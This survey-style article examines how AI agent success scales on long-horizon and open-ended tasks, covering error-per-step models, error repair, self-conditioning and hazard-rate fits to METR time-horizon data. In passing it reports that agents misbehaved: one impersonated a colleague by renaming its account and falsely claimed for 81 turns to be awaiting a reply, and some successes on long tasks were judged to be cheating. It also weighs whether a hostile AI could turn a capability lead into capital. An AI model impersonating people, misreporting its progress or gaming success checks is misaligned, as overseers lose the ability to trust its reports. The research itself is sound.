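# How AI agent performance scales in open-ended and long-horizon environments

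## What open-ended and long-horizon environments are

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in an environment over many steps, together with the software that connects the model to that environment. The model is usually a large language model, which reads and writes text, including commands for other programs. The environment can be a video game, a body of computer code, a simulated shop or the open internet. Researchers who study how agent performance scales want to know how much better an agent performs when its model improves. The pattern is familiar in chess, where better programs have climbed the rating list for decades. Researchers know much less about work that goes on for days and has no defined win, such as running a business.

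Engineers call the software around the model a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. It gives the model tools, keeps its notes and runs the loop of observation and action. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model reads the task and recent history, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, with tools for emailing suppliers, searching the web and writing to three kinds of database. A score always reflects both the model and the harness, and sometimes the harness alone causes a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut off the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

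### Long tasks and loose goals

A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another, so nobody could split it into independent parts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the AI evaluation organisation METR publishes its measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. These do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour by working in parallel. The page contrasts these with repairing a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

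The number of steps an agent takes is an unreliable measure of a task's length. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", asked somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 logged actions changed anything outside the agent. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert takes to complete it. Its time horizon is the task length at which an agent has a specified chance of success, usually 50%.

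The agent's own running time would be a poor measure of a task's length, as the figures in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) suggest. Its 17 agents worked through a computer's command line on tasks whose final goal depends on a series of sub-goals. An average run took 239 rounds of interaction, 9.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and 88.9 minutes. But the test stopped runs at 90 minutes, so the average time almost entirely reflects that limit.

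A model can also work on a long task without being able to read a long text at once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at one time, and the information a system retains between steps or sessions. In Vending-Bench, for example, most runs consumed around 25 million tokens, but the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of history at each step and had to look up anything older in its databases.

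An open-ended environment has loose or self-chosen goals, many routes to success and more possible states than anyone could list. This property is distinct from length. In Minecraft, a game in which players dig up a world made of blocks and build with what they find, obtaining one diamond takes a long chain of dependent steps, but the goal is fixed and anyone can check whether the player has the diamond. Free play in the same world sets no goal. A player might reasonably produce a castle, a working farm or a map of distant caves, and no rule ranks them. A request for one surprising sentence is also open-ended, though it takes only a single step.

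NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, falls somewhere between. It has an official way to win but an enormous number of routes there, and it generates new levels for every game, so a memorised path is useless. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) compares NetHack with the other games it uses to test language models. The easiest, BabyAI, takes about ten turns, and a person masters it in seconds. Crafter, a small game modelled on Minecraft, takes about a thousand turns and some hours to master. NetHack takes between ten thousand and a hundred thousand turns and years to master.

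Some researchers use "open-ended" differently. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one that produces a sequence of things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. The sequence is novel if, however much the observer has learned so far, some later item will be harder to predict than the ones before it. It is learnable if seeing more of the past items makes any given future item easier to predict. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because an observer soon learns all there is to learn about static. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, meets both conditions, since its successive strategies kept surprising experts who had studied the earlier ones. So a system can be open-ended in this sense while playing a game that is closed in every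 other respect. Go has far too many positions to list, but Hughes and colleagues point out that its rules keep the search for good play tractable.

According to the same paper, AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a simulated 3D world, stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training. The paper attributes this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. A flat curve can therefore reflect both an environment ceiling, which is the best result the environment allows any agent, and a shortfall that a better agent would remove.

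### The closed-game ladder

A closed-game ladder is a rating scale for a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, on which stronger players keep gaining points. The usual scale is Elo, which converts a gap in ratings into an expected score. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64% for a gap of 100 points and 91% for a gap of 400. Chess and Go support such a ladder because their rules never change and every game ends in an undisputed result. A program can also easily get an opponent of exactly its own strength by playing against itself, and it learns within minutes whether its play worked.

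For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similarly steady but smaller gain in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Their exponent of 0.55 implies about 220 points per tenfold increase, or a 59% expected score for a player with twice its opponent's computation. They could not explain why the gain is larger in Hex. In all three games, Elo rises steadily with each tenfold increase until the agents approach perfect play, then levels off because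 perfect play cannot be improved.

"Steady returns" on the Elo ladder means that every doubling of computation multiplies a player's odds against any given opponent by the same factor. Elo is a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros convert it back into playing strength, where doubling a player's strength doubles those odds, and a straight line in Elo against exponentially growing computation becomes a power law. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, treats such a line as a case of diminishing returns. Its graph shows computer chess ratings rising in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and the quality of algorithms both grew exponentially. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, chess programs needed roughly forty years to get from 1300 points to 2800, the level of a world champion.

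The settings in which researchers test agents on long or open-ended work each lack some of what makes the ladder possible.

| Environment | Fixed rules | Clear result | Quick feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, one diamond | Yes | Yes | In part: each new tool confirms progress |
| Minecraft, free play | Yes | No | No agreed measure of progress |
| Factorio, a game of building automated factories | Yes | In part: output gives a score, with no natural end | In part: poor layouts may cause trouble only later |
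| NetHack | Yes, with much hidden information | Yes, though few games end in a win | Often late |
| Simulated business | Yes, but the agent does not see them | In part: a sum of money, with no natural maximum | Daily sales, but slow news about strategy |
| Software and research work | No | Only where a test can settle the matter | From seconds to weeks |

Researchers usually run all of these environments without self-play, since the agent acts in a world instead of against an equal opponent. Each attempt also takes longer. Jones could play about a thousand evaluation matches a second on one graphics processor, whereas a single run of Vending-Bench takes five to ten hours.

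### What to plot success against

The return to capability is the change in outcome that follows a given gain in an agent's capability. On the ladder, the outcome is the odds of winning. Elsewhere it might be the share of tasks completed, the depth reached in a dungeon or the money in an account. The researcher also has to choose a measure of capability, and four are common.

The measure Jones used is training computation, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. Another is computation per attempt, the amount an agent uses while it works on the task. The two can partly replace each other. In Hex, Jones found that a player given ten times more training needed about fifteen times less search during the game to play equally well.

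A capability index scores the model itself, without regard to computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for combining many benchmarks into one scale, using models that took more than one benchmark to estimate which are harder. Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, now publishes an index built from 41 benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also plots an S-shaped curve of the expected score at each index value, which shows how performance rises with capability. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in the index brings a large gain in score. The curve flattens near the top because no score can exceed 100%.

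The last choice is the model's release date, which most graphs of AI progress use because it is public. A trend over release dates combines several changes, so it doesn't isolate the return to intelligence. Between releases, developers may increase training computation, improve their algorithms and add practice on similar tasks, and testers may allow more computation per attempt. METR also picks a suitable harness for each model before measuring it. Suppose success rises by five points a year. That is five points per doubling of computation if developers doubled their computation each year, but only about one and a half points per doubling if they multiplied it by ten. Delaying a finished model's release by six months would also change the trend without changing what the model can do.

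Whether returns appear to accelerate also depends on the unit of success. Capability on Epoch AI's scale has risen roughly linearly over time, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. A graph of METR's time horizons against Epoch's scores would therefore curve steeply upward, which would look like accelerating returns when measured in hours of human work. Neither scale is inherently more correct than the other.

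### Two expectations about returns

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect returns to shrink as plans get longer. They regard large human systems as chaotic because these contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. Beyond some point in the future, they argue, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a sensible rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer, whose work others can check piece by piece, to be far more useful than an AI chief executive. They support this with Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, because the scores cover only the narrow range of human ability and company boards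 choose executives for much besides test results.

The opposite expectation is that success keeps rising with capability, as it does on the ladder, and perhaps faster. An agent does not have to forecast the distant future if it can notice changes early and revise its plan. Money and technology also accumulate, so a small advantage can help produce the next one, and neither seems close to a physical limit. A stronger agent may have much more left to gain in business or research than in chess, where the best opponents eventually stop making mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, attribute the boldest version of this view, that superintelligence will overcome whatever slows it down, to many heads of AI companies. Kapoor et al. themselves expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. This limit differs from the one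 Barak and Edelman have in mind, since it would hold even if an agent's plans were excellent.

The disagreement matters for estimating how much power a more capable AI system could gain. Barak and Edelman compare an AI that pursues long-term plans with people who use strong AI tools for short-term work. If returns to long-range planning shrink quickly, those people lose little by setting strategy themselves, and a hostile system with better foresight would have only a modest edge over them. If returns hold up over months of work in a loosely defined setting, a moderate lead in capability could become a large lead in money and influence. Vending-Bench directly tests a small part of this, since it scores agents by their net worth. Backlund and Petersson note that many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on a system's ability to acquire capital.

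## How the error rate per step limits the length of a task

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of n steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability p. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the agent's chance of finishing is p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this model to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s) / ln(p).

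| Success per step (p) | Step error rate | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

An agent whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Its error rate per step has fallen tenfold, and when errors are rare, the number of steps in the longest task it can complete with 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by that rate. Improving from 50% to 60% per step is a larger gain in accuracy, but it extends the longest task only from 1 step to about 1.4.

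If the error rate per step falls by a constant proportion in each period, the length of task an agent can complete therefore grows exponentially. Suppose an agent starts with an error rate of 1%, and developers halve it every seven months. After five halvings, its accuracy per step has risen from 99% to 99.97%, with each gain half the size of the last, while the longest task it can complete with 50% success has grown from 69 steps to about 2,200. On a graph of accuracy, progress would seem to have nearly stopped. Seven months is roughly the doubling time that METR reported for its time horizons in 2025, and Sinha and colleagues show that ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can sustain this kind of exponential growth.

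The same formula can support a gloomier conclusion. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time). For any fixed p below 1, success falls towards zero as tasks get longer. But p can change from one model to the next, so the limit on task length depends on how far developers can reduce the error rate. If each step carried a 0.1% risk that no agent could avoid, such as a server crash that destroyed the work, even a perfect agent would face an environment ceiling of about 693 steps at 50% success.

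### Repairing errors

Real agents often fix their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − r) times the original rate. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 690.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of r from 1,403 errors in the logs of agents that operated desktop programs and websites. Without outside help, the agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks, often within a few steps. On the desktop tasks, the share ranged from 46% to 66% depending on the model. With p = 0.99 in the formula, the two averages would extend 69 steps to about 153 and 103, far short of a tenfold gain.

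The errors that remain are much harder to fix. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use agents resumed their own failed runs from the middle. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered completely at most 7.7% of the time. The test includes only errors that had already led to failure, so this result is compatible with agents repairing around half of all errors. Runs in which the agent recognised the inherited error passed only slightly more often than the rest (15.6% against 12.2%). Agents that completed more tasks were not always better at recognising errors. Kimi-K3, which succeeded on 66.9% of tasks from a clean start when allowed three attempts, recognised at most 18.5% of its inherited errors, while the far weaker OpenCUA-72B recognised up to 26.1%.

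How an agent responds to an error signal seems to matter more than whether it receives one. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often, but the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

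The recovery formula assumes that repairs add no steps, but some take many. *SecondChance* (2026) counts the agent calls used per complete recovery, including those in failed attempts. GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. At a 1% error rate, a repair that takes more than 100 calls introduces more than one new error on average, so attempting it could leave the agent with more errors than before. Agents also sometimes undid their own fixes later in the run.

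The formula also assumes that every error can be undone. An agent can restore its own notes to an earlier state, but that won't reverse a payment or unsend an email. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again after its state was restored.

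Errors that share a cause are a further problem because an agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. *SEAR* (2026) describes a robot-control agent that wrote its own test of whether the robot had put an object in the right place. The test reported success on 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent had saved the test's result in its memory as a fact, so every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores vary a good deal between runs of this system, so the faulty test may not explain the whole gap.

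Correction can be very effective when errors are independent and each step is small. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to the model chose each move, given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The harness repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. If a single call is right 99% of the time and has only one wrong alternative, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so the total number of calls rises just slightly faster than the number of steps.

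Voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the calls make. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because errors in such answers tended to occur together. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. A short description of the position contains everything the next call needs, and the prompt supplies the right strategy, neither of which is true of a business or a research project.

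### Following a plan without losing the thread

Sinha and colleagues studied how long a model can keep doing something it already knows how to do. They distinguish planning (choosing the steps) and the knowledge each step requires from execution (carrying the steps out). Their task supplies the plan and the knowledge, so only execution can go wrong. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

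The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, whereas an agent with a constant 99% accuracy would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because neither family had more than four sizes.

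The difficulty came from combining the operations. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined during a run, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant. The decline was not just earlier mistakes being carried forward, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

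To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because of the amount of text. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

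The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training used reinforcement learning to reward successful answers, which may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn independently. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their totals also failed, because the checks filled the context window and contained mistakes.

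Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, no model they tried, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the p^n model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude-4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900, a difference too small to show up on an ordinary test of single steps.

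The experiment's score requires a run without any mistakes, so it gives no credit for recovery, and the agent has far fewer possible actions than it would in a realistic setting. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures on three more realistic tests. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a mistake for many reasons.

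### When past errors are useful

Later work supports the finding that models repeat errors already in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed randomly chosen wrong answers in the conversation before a question. Models often repeated these answers, and became more susceptible as the number of mistakes grew. They also became more confident. A model's initial competence was a poor predictor of how badly the wrong answers affected it.

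An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning and keep a counter that went up by one each time. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one past reply so that its counter was too high by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which covers longer data-analysis sessions, likewise attributes the largest group of long-horizon errors to wrong intermediate results that agents carried into later work.

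Deleting errors from the history can help. Sinha and colleagues improved results by keeping only the most recent turns, though nothing in their task existed outside the conversation. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found something similar for small code-writing models. At 1.5 billion parameters, asking a model to reflect on its failed program did worse than a fresh attempt by 6.1 percentage points. At 7 billion, reflection matched a fresh attempt but used 2.5 times as much output.

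Removing a mistake from an agent's history does not undo it in a live environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value and handed their work to another model. The second model got 66% of the remaining values right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have saved the right value, but left the wrong one in place. The second model then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. So a record of past errors can mislead an agent, but it is also evidence of what still needs fixing.

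*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) challenges the idea that LLMs can't do exact work over many steps. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. It got the right answer in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. This is consistent with the p^n formula, under which 99% accuracy per call gives a 14% success rate, but about 99.75% is enough for 62%. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, never produced an answer, and counting those as failures would reduce the rate to 20%.

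Most surprisingly, the model succeeded only when the harness kept its reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues had removed such reasoning without harm, and suspected that removing it helped. But their running-total task needs only one number from the previous turn, while MD5 needs four numbers, a position in the procedure and the right next tool.

### Testing the assumptions

Assuming that steps are independent can make the predicted success rate too high or too low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the exact version of the model, which multiplies the probability of getting each step right given that all earlier steps were right. This version holds whether or not the steps are independent. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on average, but it never fails on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It will complete about 62% of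 69-step tasks, rather than the 50% predicted from the average, and its success rate will never fall below half, however long the tasks become. An average step error rate can therefore make long tasks look harder than they are.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind when it tested 19 models on office-style jobs that required calls to other software, both singly and in chains of up to 20. Excluding chains that no model ever passed, the models succeeded on 74% of 20-part chains, whereas multiplying their success rates on the separate parts would give 41%. Agents that completed the early parts of a chain tended to complete the later ones too. But some of the gap comes from the scoring, which checked only the final result and the earlier parts that later work depended on, so a 20-part chain may have required fewer than 20 successes.

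Self-conditioning has the opposite effect, since one error makes the next more likely. A task's length alone can also raise the error rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that the error rate in tracking a changing state rose by about a tenth of a percentage point with each step, over tasks of up to 60 steps. If an agent's error rate started at 1% and rose at that pace, its chance of success would fall to 50% after about 28 steps, instead of 69 at a constant 1%. Only hazard rates fitted to data can show which effect is stronger on a given set of tasks.

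The assumption that every step is equally likely to succeed is also doubtful. Grouping steps doesn't change the amount of work the formula predicts, since ten steps at 99% make one larger step at 90.4%. But if 68 steps are trivial and the last one succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds half the time, and making the agent more careful on the first 68 doesn't help. Wan and colleagues saw failures concentrate in this way. In 77% of the failed 20-part runs, the agent had done everything correctly in the software and then reported a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of those failures came from two of the nine simulated settings. In Serval's ledger, the model became worse at spotting duplicate records after step 200, partly because the later steps were harder, since only late records could repeat something from 150 or 300 steps earlier.

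A more serious omission in open-ended settings is that an agent can carry out every step well and still fail because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Sinha and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility by supplying the plan. Wang and colleagues found that the median fault entered 18% of the way through a failed run. In 13 of the 95 runs, the fault arose while the system was still settling the goal, the permissions or the test of success. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from Alex Turner made a few bad decisions at the start and then acted consistently on a false belief, rather than making a new error on each turn.

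A lower error rate per step does not help with such a failure, and may only let the agent go further in the wrong direction. The formula also does not account for an agent that never discovers a better strategy, stops too soon, or loses track of its business during a simulated year. It requires a value for n, which free play in Minecraft does not have. When the outcome is a sum of money, most errors reduce the amount without ending the run, so the agent may not fail at any single point.

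## Whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task

An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. This rate could stay level, fall or rise as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed the simplest possibility, a constant hazard rate. Under this assumption, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/half-life).

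This is the p^n formula with human working time in place of the number of steps, so it doesn't require defining a step. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of the tasks that take a human two hours, a quarter of those that take four hours and one in sixteen of those that take eight.

The 50% time horizon is the half-life. The horizon t at any other success rate p comes from setting 2^(−t/half-life) equal to p, which gives t = half-life × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, since three 80% chances in a row multiply to 51%. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides it by about ten.

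### How well a constant hazard fits

Ord compared this model with the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons. Its 170 tasks mostly involve software and research engineering. For each agent, METR had fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. That curve has two adjustable parameters, the 50% horizon and the steepness, whereas a constant hazard has only one. Ord drew the constant-hazard curve for six agents and found that it fitted some better than the logistic curve and others worse, but about as well overall. He preferred it because it was simpler, though he did no formal statistical comparison. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes,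 which is well within the measurement error.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The second inference is doubtful, because an agent that consistently repairs half of its errors would have a lower but still constant risk of failure. A constant risk is therefore compatible with the repair rates in the studies of computer-use agents described earlier.

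The human results did not follow the same pattern. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The graph also combined people of different ability, which Ord pointed out would make success fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

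### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ), where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. The parameter λ sets the scale, and halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. The parameter κ sets the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so the hazard falls with length if κ is below 1, rises if κ is above 1, and stays constant if κ is exactly 1, as in the half-life model.

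Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord says the values cluster around 0.6. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9. For humans, κ was about 0.37. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the length of the task doubles.

This persuaded Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, he noted, because a curve with a second adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

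For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means a lower success rate on tasks shorter than the horizon and a higher one on longer tasks. For example, three agents with the same 50% horizon and κ of 1, 0.6 and 0.37 would succeed 93%, 84% and 74% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as that horizon. On tasks ten times as long, they would succeed 0.1%, 6% and 20% of the time. The human value of κ, 0.37, also accounts for the result that puzzled Ord in 2025. With that κ and a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours, the predicted success rate at 12 hours is 22%.

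κ hardly changed as AI models improved, and nearly all of the progress showed up in λ. If that continues, horizons at every success rate will grow by the same factor, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons will not close. A passage in the web version of the half-life paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), argues that equal growth at every success rate means the hazard is falling by that same factor at every point in a task, whatever the shape of the curve. But this is true only of a constant hazard. With κ = 0.6, halving the hazard everywhere makes every horizon 3.2 times as long, and doubling the horizons takes a reduction of only 34%. If the Weibull curve is right, a given cut in the failure rate therefore brings a larger return than the half-life model predicts.

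Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave as Ord expected. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which a more human-like κ would have explained perfectly. However, Hamilton estimated that its κ was similar to other agents' and its λ was similar to humans'. Ord could not explain this and suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

### Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons

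The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon looks like a convenient test of whether the hazard is constant. With a constant hazard, the ratio is about 1/3.1. At κ = 0.6, it is 0.32^(1/0.6), or about 1/6.6. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six recent models from the data file that METR publishes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
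|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Every ratio is above 3.1, and most are close to what κ = 0.6 would give. However, METR reads both horizons off the same fitted logistic curve, so the ratio reflects only the steepness of that curve and does not directly test whether the risk of failure stays constant. In a January note, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two adjustable parameters cannot fit the top and bottom separately. As a result, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves only on very long tasks.

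A few failures on easy tasks can also greatly change the ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon. In a March research note, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio dropped from about 10 to less than 4.5. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent fails a few of them, the fitted curve has to become shallower everywhere.

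Errors in the recorded human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts take within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Some tasks recorded as short are actually long, which lowers the apparent success rate on short tasks and the 80% horizon with it. Cheating can raise the apparent success rate on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks of over eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Both errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which makes the hazard seem to fall faster than it does.

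The differences between the models in the table may be mostly noise. METR tested how well various curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the predictions were best when every model had the same steepness. The Weibull curve and the ordinary logistic curve did about equally well, so this comparison gives little reason to choose between them.

### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

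METR's one-hour and eight-hour results come from different tasks, so a lower hazard rate on the eight-hour tasks does not necessarily mean that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour. For very short tasks, the pooled hazard is the average, 0.55. On three-hour tasks, an agent succeeds at 74% of the easy ones but only 5% of the hard ones. Nearly all of the successes therefore come from the easy half, and the pooled hazard drops to about 0.16. The 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, even though every task has a constant hazard.

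Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao proved how widely it applies. If a logistic curve like METR's puts the 80% horizon at no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. All six models in the table meet that condition. Every Weibull curve with κ below 1, including all of Hamilton's, is also a mixture of constant hazards. Other mixtures, in which the hazard rises during each task, produce the same curves too, so measuring the curves more accurately could not rule out a rising hazard.

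METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even at the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it also looked at the model's results on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

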